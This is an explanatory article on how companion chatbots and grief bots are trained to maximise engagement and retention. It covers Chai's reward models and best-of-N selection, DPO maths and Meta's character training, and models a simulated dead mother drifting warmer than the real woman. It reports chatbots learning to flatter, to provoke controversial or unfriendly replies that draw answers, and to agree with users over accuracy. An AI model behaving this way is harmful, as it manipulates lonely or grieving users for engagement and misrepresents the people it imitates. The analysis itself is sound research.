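# How training for engagement reshapes AI companions and simulated people

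## Companion products, simulated people and how their makers measure success

A companion product is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance, emotional support or conversation with an imitation of a particular person, often a relative who has died. A session with an ordinary assistant ends once it has answered a question, but Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026) describes a companion as having a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user.

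The companies that run these products measure how long people talk and how often they return, and they often use those measurements to decide how the chatbot should behave. Over time, many small adjustments can change how affectionate the character is, how readily it agrees, and how it responds when the user wants to leave. Users may not notice these changes in an invented character, but when a chatbot imitates somebody's mother, her children can compare it with the way they remember her.

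### The products and their users

Replika and Nomi are built around a single companion, though Nomi lets subscribers create more than one. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through both apps and three others in November 2025 for *Playing Games with My Heart*. Replika asks new users many questions about what they want and about their mental health, then presents the companion as an animated figure in a room the user can furnish. Nomi users describe their companion in free text. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

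Character platforms such as Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz offer a catalogue of characters rather than a single companion, and other users wrote many of them. The two designs overlap. Rauh and colleagues set out to study apps with one companion each but had to widen their scope, because most apps marketed as companions allow several.

A grief bot, or deadbot, talks like someone who has died. Project December, one of the earliest services, let Joshua Barbeau make a chatbot of his fiancée, who had died in 2012. HereAfter AI sells relatives a service that answers their questions in the person's recorded voice. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier made a chatbot of a friend, Roman, who died in a car accident, according to *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). A bot can also be made while the person is still alive. The journalist David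 Kushner built "MomBot" from his 92-year-old mother to prepare for her death.

People also use general assistants for comfort. ChatGPT's app passed one billion monthly users in June 2026, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). If only 3% of them used it for comfort, that would be 30 million people, roughly the audience of a leading companion app.

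User figures for the companion apps come from different sources, so adding them together would be misleading. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI each report millions of users, according to Muldoon and Parke's *Cruel companionship* (2025). The most detailed numbers come from MiniMax, the Chinese AI developer that owns Talkie and its domestic version, Xingye, and that had to disclose business data to seek a stock market listing in Hong Kong. The two apps averaged 20.05 million monthly active users in the first nine months of 2025. Tracker data in a Chinese market note, *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), put Talkie alone above 30 million in July 2026, and the note lists PolyBuzz among the leading Chinese-made apps abroad. The tracker and the company may count users differently, so the gap between 20 and 30 million is weak evidence of growth.

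The best recent figure for Character.AI comes from state attorneys general who are fighting the sale of its data in court. They say the company, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, holds the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Many of these accounts may be dormant, so the number of active users may be lower.

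Teenagers are a large part of the audience. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox et al., 2025) cites the 52% figure as a particular cause for concern.

### People who come for comfort

People use these apps for many reasons, including games, erotica and practice at conversation. A comfort-seeking user comes mainly to be soothed, reassured or accepted, which is an ordinary purpose. In a global survey from June 2025, cited by Rauh and colleagues, 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. A figure that high presumably includes people who did so once as well as people who do so every night.

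Talking to the dead is not a sign of illness either. Hatherley and colleagues draw on research into "continuing bonds", the inner relationships that bereaved people keep up through photographs, graves, online memorials and imagined conversations. These bonds can let people say goodbye or settle unfinished business, but many bereaved people hide them for fear of seeming unwell. Chatting with a simulated parent after work does not meet the criteria for prolonged grief disorder, which require serious distress or impairment that lasts at least six or twelve months, depending on the manual, and goes beyond what the person's culture would expect.

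Most users who have spoken publicly also know they are talking to a program, but it can still move them. MomBot made Kushner cry, and Barbeau said of his simulated fiancée, "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica," adding that emotions are not an intellectual thing.

Suppose a grown daughter talks each evening to a simulation of her dead mother. The mother loved her but seldom said so. She asked practical questions, gave short answers, and ended phone calls after ten minutes or so with something like "Right, I'll let you get on." A high-fidelity simulation, one that behaves as the real woman did or would have, would do the same, giving the daughter some comfort before a brisk goodnight.

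*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how bereaved people judge a simulation. Sixteen participants each spent about 20 minutes typing to each of two simulated versions of someone they had lost. One version spoke as the dead person and the other spoke about them. The participants cared more about tone, word choice and rhythm than about facts. For one man, a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used ended the illusion for good. One woman recognised her grandmother in the version that talked at her without any real dialogue, because her grandmother had done the same, but the recognition brought her little comfort. Another participant complained that the replies were dry and lacked lines like "I love you more". These were single sessions of about an hour, with a researcher passing the messages back and forth, so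 they can't show how common each reaction is. Still, the group of sixteen included both a wish for the person as they had been and a wish for more affection than the chatbot gave.

### How a persona is put together

The persona is the stable character that a chatbot presents through its manner, values, memories and way of treating the user. A language model generates what the persona says. The model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training it on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Given "I'm tired tonight, Mum", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one of the likelier ones, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

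To make the reply sound like a particular character, the software puts a written description before the conversation, where the user normally does not see it. Manning and colleagues did little more than this. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, each participant's account of the dead person's personality and way of speaking, and for one version they told it to answer in the first person. The daughter's description might read, "reserved, dry, keen on her garden, keeps phone calls short."

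The model's weights do not change while it chats, so the software mostly handles memory by saving facts and old messages, picking out the ones that seem relevant, and adding them to the text the model reads before it replies. This lets the simulated mother ask about Tuesday's dentist appointment. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) argued that this kind of memory makes using a system feel more like a relationship and so deepens attachment.

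Later training goes further by changing the model's weights. The makers of a grief bot may fine-tune a model by training it a little more on a small set of texts, such as the dead person's messages, emails and journals. A company may also train its model on how users responded to earlier replies.

Each character has its own description and memories, but a platform's characters usually share the same weights, since a separate large model for each would cost far too much. MiniMax, for instance, runs Talkie's characters on its own general models. Retraining a shared model therefore changes every character that runs on it, including the pirate captain and the dead mother, even though their descriptions stay the same. The mother's description still reads "reserved", but it only shifts the probabilities that the weights produce. If the new weights make affectionate sentences more likely for every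 character, her replies start from a warmer default. Fine-tuning on her own messages would only partly prevent this, because the developer starts from a general model and has to repeat the fine-tuning whenever a new one replaces it.

### Rewards and tests

In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies and each reply receives a score. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, regardless of why they scored well. The score, called the reward signal, can be anything a company can count, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, or a 1 if the user wrote back and a 0 if not.

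Waiting for real people to react to every trial reply would be slow, so engineers usually train a second model, the reward model, on past conversations. It predicts the reward signal for a reply that no user has seen. Chai, for example, has built reward models that predict whether the user will continue the conversation.

Suppose the daughter writes that work was horrible. Two possible replies are "You'll manage. You always do." and "Oh, darling, tell me everything." If past users answered messages like the second more often, the reward model might put the chance that she writes back at a hypothetical 60% for the first reply and 80% for the second. Training on those scores makes the second kind of reply more common. The first may well be what her mother would have said, but the scores don't measure that.

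Companies use A/B tests to check whether a change worked. They randomly assign users to the old version or the new one, then compare the results. Suppose 50,000 people get each version, and a month later 4,000 people with the old version and 4,250 with the new one are still active. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in other respects, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the company can conclude that the new version kept more people. The test does not show whether they stayed because the chatbot was a better companion or because it was harder to leave.

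### What companies count, and how it pays

Engagement is the general term for measured use of a product. Session length is the time, or the number of messages, between opening the app and leaving it. Daily active users is the number of different people, counted in practice as accounts or devices, who use the product on a given day. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who are still using the product 30 days after they started. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 June and 80 of them open it on 1 July, day-30 retention is 8%.

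Keeping users is hard for companion apps. By the end of September 2025, people had activated Talkie or Xingye on 147 million devices, but the two apps averaged about 20 million monthly active users that year. Even allowing for people who own several devices, most who tried the apps had evidently stopped using them.

Each source of revenue depends on these measures somewhat differently. A subscription brings in money for as long as the user renews. If a fixed share *r* of subscribers renews each month, the average subscriber pays for 1/(1 − *r*) months, so raising renewal from 80% to 90% extends the average subscription from five months to ten and doubles the income from the same sign-ups. Advertisers pay by the view or the click, so apps earn more from frequent and long visits. In-app purchases usually run through a virtual currency, which all five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined sell.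 Users who expect to see a character again spend it on gifts and clothes for the character or on more and better generated content.

Talkie and Xingye earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025: $11.19 million from advertising, $6.60 million from subscriptions and $0.96 million from top-ups of virtual currency. Talkie's reliance on advertising is unusual. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, finds that essentially all AI revenue so far has come from subscriptions and usage charges. Talkie's advertising brought in about 56 cents per monthly user over the nine months, so the business needs a great many returning users. MiniMax attributes the growth of its consumer income partly to higher engagement and refers to "our strategy to drive user engagement and retention".

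Conversation also costs money, because every reply uses rented computing power. That expense made up more than 90% of MiniMax's cost of sales, and less than five cents of each dollar from its consumer products remained after such costs. A subscriber on a flat fee who talks for three hours a night may be less profitable than one who talks for ten minutes and renews for years. A company that looked only at its subscription accounts might be content with a simulated mother who keeps her calls short, as long as the daughter comes back the next evening. Advertising income gives companies a reason to prolong the calls.

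Character.AI filed for bankruptcy despite high engagement. The company told the court that it had "amassed a large and engaged user base" but could not generate enough cash to continue in its present form, and it blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). On 2 December 2026, it chose a buyer for its app, brand and AI models at a little over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) assured users that the platform would keep running. The sale, which still faces a court hearing in December, also covers 21 million user accounts, according to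 The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

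## How a chatbot learns which replies keep people talking

Most companion companies keep their training methods private. The most detailed public account comes from Chai Research, which runs the character app Chai. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company used its customers' behaviour to choose what its chatbots would say. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a freely available model with six billion weights, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data made it dull. GPT-J is tiny and outdated by current standards, but later systems use many of the same steps.

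### Turning behaviour into labels

To train a reward model, engineers need many replies labeled good or bad. Paying people to label them is slow, and those people can't easily judge whether someone else would find a reply engaging. Irvine and colleagues instead derived the labels from what Chai's users had already done.

Their main label depends on whether the conversation went on. The label *y* for the chatbot's *i*-th reply is:

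*y*ᵢ = 1 if the user sent at least *K* more messages after reply *i*

*y*ᵢ = 0 if the user sent fewer than *K*

The company chooses *K*. If *K* is 1, every reply that the user answered counts as engaging and only the last one fails. If *K* is 2, a conversation with ten replies yields eight successes and two failures. (The formula printed in the paper puts one reply in both groups, but the authors' explanation of *K* makes the meaning clear.)

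This rule is crude because it ignores why the user left or kept talking. The chatbot's last reply gets a 0 whether the user left in disgust, got off the train or said goodnight happily, while a reply that irritates someone into arguing gets a 1.

A second label uses Chai's retry button, which replaces a reply with a new one. A reply gets a 0 if the user pressed retry and a 1 otherwise. A third label combines the two, giving a 1 only when the user kept talking and did not press retry. The team also tried star ratings, but 84% of rated replies had the maximum four stars, which left few examples of bad replies to learn from.

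The dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. A conversation with ten chatbot replies appeared ten times, so the number of separate conversations was much smaller. Still, Chai Research reported in a blog post about the same work that its chatbots sent more than 70 million replies a day and that users retried about 20% of them. That is about 14 million retry signals a day, collected without paid annotators.

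### Scoring the drafts

The reward model was itself a small language model, usually a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Its score for a proposed reply was the estimated probability of a 1:

*R*(reply) = P(*y* = 1, given the reply and the conversation so far)

A reward model trained to predict whether a conversation will continue learns which features of a reply tend to come before continuation, even if they don't cause it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it examined, messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Romance may have kept people talking, or it may have turned up in conversations that were going to be long anyway. In either case, the reward model could learn to score romantic replies highly.

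Chai put the reward model to work through best-of-*N* selection. For each message from a user, the chatbot wrote *N* drafts, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

reply sent = the draft *r* with the largest *R*(*r*), among *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ɴ

Suppose one in five of the simulated mother's drafts ends with a question, and the reward model always scores those drafts highest. If the chatbot writes one draft per reply, the daughter gets a question 20% of the time. If it writes four and sends the highest-scoring one, the chance of a question is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With sixteen drafts, it is 97%. The daughter would find her simulated mother much more inquisitive, though the chatbot's weights and the mother's written description hadn't changed. If the company switched off the selection, the simulated mother would go back to ending 20% of her replies with a question.

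Chai normally used four drafts. Raising that to sixteen made conversations about 14% longer, but every extra draft takes computing power and can add delay. When the team deliberately slowed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

The reward model had a surprisingly large effect, given that it had roughly a fiftieth as many weights as the chatbot whose drafts it judged. In one test, adding it lengthened conversations by about 37%, while switching to a different fine-tuned version of GPT-J lengthened them by about 17%. More training data helped more than a bigger reward model, which favours companies that already have many users. Ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many weights added 5.

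### Longer conversations and returning users

The team first compared versions over about twelve hours, using average conversation length. The more promising ones went into month-long A/B tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users. One of these tests compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retry rate | Change in day-30 retention |
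|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The percentages are relative to the chatbot without a reward model, and Irvine and colleagues withheld that chatbot's retention rate. If it was 8%, a 30.3% increase would bring it to 10.4%, so 1,042 of every 10,000 new users would be active on day 30 instead of 800.

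The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention the least of the three. Predicting retries barely changed conversation length but raised retention twice as much as that label did. This difference is about twice the combined margin of error, so it is probably real. The smaller gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could be due to chance.

The version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. This doesn't fit well with the paper's assumption that people who find a chatbot captivating will both talk longer and return more often. The abstract even presents a rise of up to 70% in conversation length as translating into the 30% rise in retention. A likely explanation for the mismatch is that a retry marks a reply the user disliked, whereas conversations end for many reasons. Avoiding bad replies may therefore do more to bring users back the next month than making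 conversations longer.

The measure a company puts first therefore matters for the simulated mother. Chai Research called retention its "north star metric" but used conversation length as a stand-in, because a retention test takes a month and may expose thousands of people to a bad chatbot. A company that relied only on conversation length would have picked the wrong version from this table.

Irvine and colleagues measured how much people used the chatbots, not what the winning replies were like. Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University examined the content of replies in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). They took 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had opened to the public, along with the users' messages, and trained several scoring models on them. They then had BlenderBot write 20 drafts for each reply and picked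 the draft with the top score. One of the training labels was whether the user replied at all, which is Chai's rule with *K* set to 1.

Selecting for that label raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, as judged by a language model. Replies that asked for information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%. Human raters did not prefer the selected replies to BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The researchers suspected that the selected replies were provoking people into answering once more.

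Pang and colleagues then changed the label, giving a 1 only when the user's next message was joyful and at least five words long. Controversial replies fell to 8.5%, unfriendly ones fell to 6%, and human raters now preferred the new replies. The method and the logs were the same, so the choice of label accounts for the difference. They applied the lesson directly to Chai's approach, saying that engagement measures have bad side effects and that a different signal can reduce them. The direction of those effects presumably also depends on the audience, since a provocation that gets an answer from someone testing a chatbot may drive away someone who came to be consoled.

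### Training that changes the weights

Best-of-*N* selection requires extra computation for every message. Training the chatbot to produce the high-scoring reply at the first attempt takes more computation at the start and less afterwards. Chai Research planned to do this, and promised a second part to its blog post on using reinforcement learning to match best-of-*N* with a single draft.

Chasing the reward alone would be risky. The reward model is only reliable for replies resembling those it learned from, and a chatbot could end up repeating whatever odd phrase happened to score best. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual goal, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

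average reward − *β* × KL(new model, old model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number *β* sets the price of moving. For any conversation *x* and reply *y*, the best possible new model is:

new probability of *y* = old probability of *y* × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

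Here *r* is the reward, exp is the exponential function, and *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. Rearranging the goal gives *β* log *Z*(*x*) − *β* × KL(new model, *π*\*), where *π*\* is the model this formula describes. Training cannot change the first term. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when the new model equals *π*\*, so *π*\* maximizes the goal.

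The two replies from the mother example show what *β* does. Suppose the old model has only these two replies when the daughter complains about work. It says "You'll manage. You always do." 90% of the time and "Oh, darling, tell me everything." 10% of the time. The reward is the predicted chance of an answer, 0.6 for the first reply and 0.8 for the second. Training multiplies the odds of the second reply by exp(0.2/*β*).

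| *β* | Chance of the second reply after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |

A small difference in reward can therefore reverse a strong habit if the penalty for departing from the starting model is small. Repeated training has the same effect, though each round could look modest by itself. If the company treats the *β* = 0.1 model as the new starting point and trains again with the same rewards, the probability of the second reply rises from 45% to 86%.

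The old probabilities still affect the result. A reply that doesn't fit the mother's "reserved" description needs a higher reward to become likely, and a reply with a probability of zero stays at zero. The formula describes an ideal that real training only approaches, but it shows how this kind of training can go further than best-of-*N*. Best-of-*N* can make a particular reply at most *N* times as likely as it was, while training with a small enough *β* has no such fixed limit.

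Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to derive direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely and the other less so. Chai Research's *Applied Research* page now lists DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback alongside reward models and rejection sampling, so the company evidently now does more than choose between drafts. Its goals look much the same, since *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later Chai paper, still evaluated chatbots by retention and engagement, and named engagement as the main objective.

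### XiaoIce and Replika

Companies were designing chatbots for engagement well before they had large language models. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014, and it later attracted 660 million users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team judged it by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges before a conversation ended. They treated a conversation as a series of decisions and tried to find the choices that produced the most turns. At each turn the system chose a skill (such as comforting the user or recommending a song) or a particular response, and the user's reaction supplied the reward.

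XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session. Its longest session in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and included 7,151 turns. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presented that session as a sign of the chatbot's value to users.

Microsoft's engineers saw that the measure could mislead them. Bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can add turns to a conversation but put people off coming back. Useful skills can shorten a conversation because the user gets what they wanted, while building trust. The team therefore averaged the figure over one to six months, hoping that replies that wore people out would eventually lower it. Chai's retention table, from five years later, supports their worry about short-term conversation length.

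The engineers also used data to design the character. They analysed conversations between millions of people and excluded users who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the remaining "desired" users were young women, so for the Chinese messaging app WeChat they wrote XiaoIce as an 18-year-old girl who was always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. People made that decision and wrote it down, but a reward model may shift a character's manner without anyone having decided that it should.

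In an undated post about safety, Replika said that it fine-tunes its language model on users' up and down votes on messages. It acknowledged that people upvote replies that agree with them, so the model can learn to put likability ahead of accuracy. It might even agree with a user who writes "I'm not good enough". Unlike continued chatting, a vote records the user's opinion of the reply, but only at that moment. The post does not establish that Replika trains on session length or retention.

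### Learning from live conversations

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Meta, which has trained models on signals from its own products and tested the results on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI assistant. They chose it partly because it correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The hearted replies may not be what kept them active, since happier users may simply give more hearts.

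Users put hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, but that was enough for the team to train a reward model to predict them. The team then added this model's score to others for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The larger weight also cut the model's helpfulness score by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most visible change in the replies was a more cheerful tone.

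People often leave a heart as they are signing off, so the training also had the unwanted effect of teaching the chatbot to say goodbye. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still there. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A reward for continued conversation would instead encourage follow-up questions and discourage goodbyes.

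Meta's work on invented characters is closer to the companion apps. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement, which they measured by how many people used the characters from day to day and how much those people used them. After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared each new version with its predecessor in a week-long A/B test. Seven of the eight versions tested increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in how much people used the characters.

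The main reward in this system came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Predictions of users' behaviour were secondary. One model estimated the chance that the user would send another message within ten minutes, and another estimated the chance of a thumbs-up. Meta generated several replies to real users' messages, used the reward models to help pick the best, and trained the chatbot on those. This amounts to best-of-*N* selection done before release, so its effects end up in the model's weights.

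Nie and colleagues advised against using the behavioural predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, for example, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model can learn to flatter. The share of positive signals also differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can base its scores on the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.

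The team relied too heavily on a reward model when training its twelfth version. The model trained on user traffic scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, but real users' engagement per person fell by 2.9%. The characters also used far more emojis. For later versions, the team treated a score above 65% as a warning.

One of Meta's results suggests that training for engagement need not make a model worse at staying in character. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The annotators had been marking those lapses and rewriting some of the replies, so the model was learning to stay in character while learning to engage. Checks like these can keep a model consistent with a written description, but they can't establish whether that description adequately captures a real person,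 such as somebody's mother.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes training chatbots on what users write as well as how they behave, a method it calls reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). The researchers started with WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, in which 26.5% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback. In one version of RLHI, the chatbot rewrites its reply using the feedback and learns to prefer the rewrite. In the other, the chatbot writes 64 candidate replies, a reward model scores them using a summary of that user's past preferences, and the chatbot learns to favour the best candidate over the worst.

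A correction such as "shorter, please" carries much more information than a 1 or a 0, and it lets a user ask for less. But what a model learns from corrections depends on who makes them. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred serious, formal replies and 4.9% preferred casual, friendly ones. Users of a companion app would probably teach a model something different.

Jin and colleagues trained on stored conversations rather than in a live product, and they replaced ChatGPT's replies with replies from one of Meta's models. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that also learns from users' follow-up messages. When a follow-up has nothing to do with the previous reply, the method leaves the model almost unchanged. Under Chai's continuation label, by contrast, a reply counts as a success even if the user responds by changing the subject.

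### Which companies are known to do this

Chai is the clearest case among the companion apps because it has published that it uses continuation and retry signals and that it aims to raise retention. Meta has documented using hearts for its assistant, and predicted continuation and thumbs-up for its characters. Replika has confirmed that it trains on votes. Microsoft set conversation length as XiaoIce's target, but its engineers pursued much of it through design and trial and error.

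Much less is known about the others. Nie and colleagues described the methods of both Character.AI and Replika as opaque, despite Replika's post about votes. MiniMax says its strategy for Talkie is to drive engagement and retention, but that does not by itself show what its models learn from. Nomi, PolyBuzz and the grief-bot services HereAfter AI and Project December are not known to train on users' engagement, but they have not published their methods, so this is only weak evidence that they don't.

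Outsiders can try to infer a chatbot's reward from its conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to transcripts from Replika and other chatbots to look for the reward that would best explain each one's replies. This method describes the chatbot as if it were pursuing that reward, but it cannot establish what the company trained it on, because different training methods can produce similar replies.

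A small company may not know everything that shaped its own chatbot's replies. Many firms build on a general model from a larger developer, and that model may have been trained on user ratings. OpenAI, for example, has used thumbs-up data in training ChatGPT. A grief bot built on such a model could reflect what millions of other people liked, even if its maker has never recorded whether its own customers wrote back.

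## How a simulated parent becomes warmer than the real one

The daughter in the running example remembers how her mother talked, so she can at least try to judge the likeness. If the simulated mother grows more affectionate over the months, the simulation has become less accurate, even if the daughter likes the change. Training for retention could cause that drift even if no one at the company asked for it.

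No public study appears to have tracked a deployed grief bot's character while its maker trained the model to retain users. In 2026, Manning and colleagues knew of no earlier study of people's hands-on experience with such chatbots. The claim that this training changes a grief bot's character is therefore an inference. Researchers have measured several of the steps behind it, but separately and mostly in other kinds of chatbot.

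### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A daughter talks to a model of her mother, which is given the description "reserved, dry, keen on her garden". A reply counts as warm if it expresses affection or urges the daughter to say more. A faithful model gives a warm reply 20% of the time, and its other replies are more like "You'll manage. You always do."

The company then adds best-of-*N* selection, using a reward model that always scores warm drafts above reserved ones. As with her questions earlier, selection amplifies the habit: a fifth of the drafts are warm, but 59% of replies are warm when chosen from four drafts, and 97% when chosen from sixteen. A real reward model would be less consistent. If warmth decided the ranking for half of the daughter's messages and didn't affect it for the other half, best-of-4 would produce warm replies about 40% of the time, still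 double the faithful rate of 20%.

The effect of training the weights depends on the size of the difference in reward as well as its direction. Suppose users are 6 percentage points more likely to come back after a warm reply, a reward gap of 0.06, and the company sets the penalty *β* at 0.02. By the formula in the previous section, one round of training multiplies the odds of a warm reply by exp(0.06/0.02), or about 20. The odds rise from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to about 5.0 after one round, and to about 101 after a second round that starts from the result of the first.

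| How the company produces the mother's replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|
| Faithful model, one draft | 20% |
| Faithful model, best of 4 drafts | 59% |
| Faithful model, best of 16 drafts | 97% |
| One round of weight training, one draft | 83% |
| Two rounds of weight training, one draft | 99% |

With *β* at 0.1 instead of 0.02, one round would raise warm replies only to 31%. The outcome also depends on which model the penalty measures distance from. If that were always the original faithful model, the mother's warm replies would stay at 83% however many times the company repeated the training with the same rewards. They reach 99% only because the company switches the reference to the 83% model.

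Meta's practice for its invented characters lies somewhere in between. Nie and colleagues started each version from the same general model, Llama 3.1, but trained it on replies selected from the output of recent versions, so a habit could pass from one version to the next. During reinforcement learning, their reference model was a moving average of earlier stages of the model being trained, so it gradually followed the model it was supposed to restrain.

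### How the mix of users tips the result

The example so far treats all users alike, but plenty of people find a gushing chatbot tiresome. Divide the users into comfort-seekers and everyone else, meaning those who came for a game, a story or an argument. Warm replies raise the share of comfort-seekers who return the following week by 15 points and lower the share of the others by 5. If comfort-seekers supply a fraction *p* of the training data, the average gain from warmth is:

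0.15*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.20*p* − 0.05

The gain is zero when *p* is 25%. Training makes the simulated mother warmer when *p* is higher and a little more reserved when it is lower. The gap of 0.06 in the worked example corresponds to an audience of 55% comfort-seekers.

The share of comfort-seekers in an audience can cross the 25% line without anyone's preferences changing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who join in the same week, 200 are comfort-seekers. Even with the original, reserved style, 70% of the comfort-seekers return each week, against 55% of the others, perhaps because nightly chats become a habit while people tire of games. The last column of this table gives the share of warm replies after one round of training on the remaining people, starting from 20% each time with *β* at 0.02.

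| Weeks after joining | Comfort-seekers left | Others left | Comfort-seekers' share | Warm replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 140 | 440 | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 98 | 242 | 29% | 27% |
| 4 | 48 | 73 | 40% | 52% |

Comfort-seekers pass 25% during the second week. A company that trained on the first day's data would have made the mother cooler, while training on the fourth week's data would make her warm more than half the time. No one's tastes have changed, but many of the people who would have objected to the warmth have left and no longer supply data.

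A real company keeps signing up new users, which slows the change considerably. If 1,000 people join every week in the same proportions, comfort-seekers level off at 27% of active users, just above the threshold, and a round of training would raise warm replies only from 20% to 24%. However, the training data usually counts messages rather than people. Chai's dataset, for example, had an entry for every reply, so users who wrote more had more influence. If comfort-seekers write twice as much as the others, they supply 43% of the data, and the same round of training would raise warm replies to 60%.

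Adopting the warm style then changes the audience further. In the extreme case where every reply becomes warm, 85% of comfort-seekers and 50% of the others return each week. With the same 1,000 sign-ups a week, the number of active users eventually grows from about 2,440 to 2,930. The comfort-seekers' share rises from 27% to 45%, so the next round of training will reward warmth more than before. The company would count the change as a success because it has 20% more active users. The number of other users has fallen by a tenth, but the company would see that only if it looked at the two groups separately.

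The calculation assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the two groups. A good reward model could partly distinguish them by what people write, and it would then give warmth high scores mainly in conversations with comfort-seekers. (A later section covers this kind of adaptation to the individual.) People playing pirates would be spared the extra warmth, but the simulated mother would become warmer sooner.

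Companies can also correct the mix of conversations they train on. Nie and colleagues capped each character at 3% of the training conversations and balanced short conversations with long ones to serve both newcomers and heavy users. This sampling would weaken the tipping effect, but the reward would still not account for the mother's real manner.

### Why nothing pulls her back

The reward depends on what users do. The real mother isn't a user, so she can't press retry or object that she never called anyone "darling". The penalty *β* keeps the new model close to an older model, whether or not the older one resembled her. The 20% at the start of the example already includes the effect of the word "reserved" in her description, and training multiplied the odds from there.

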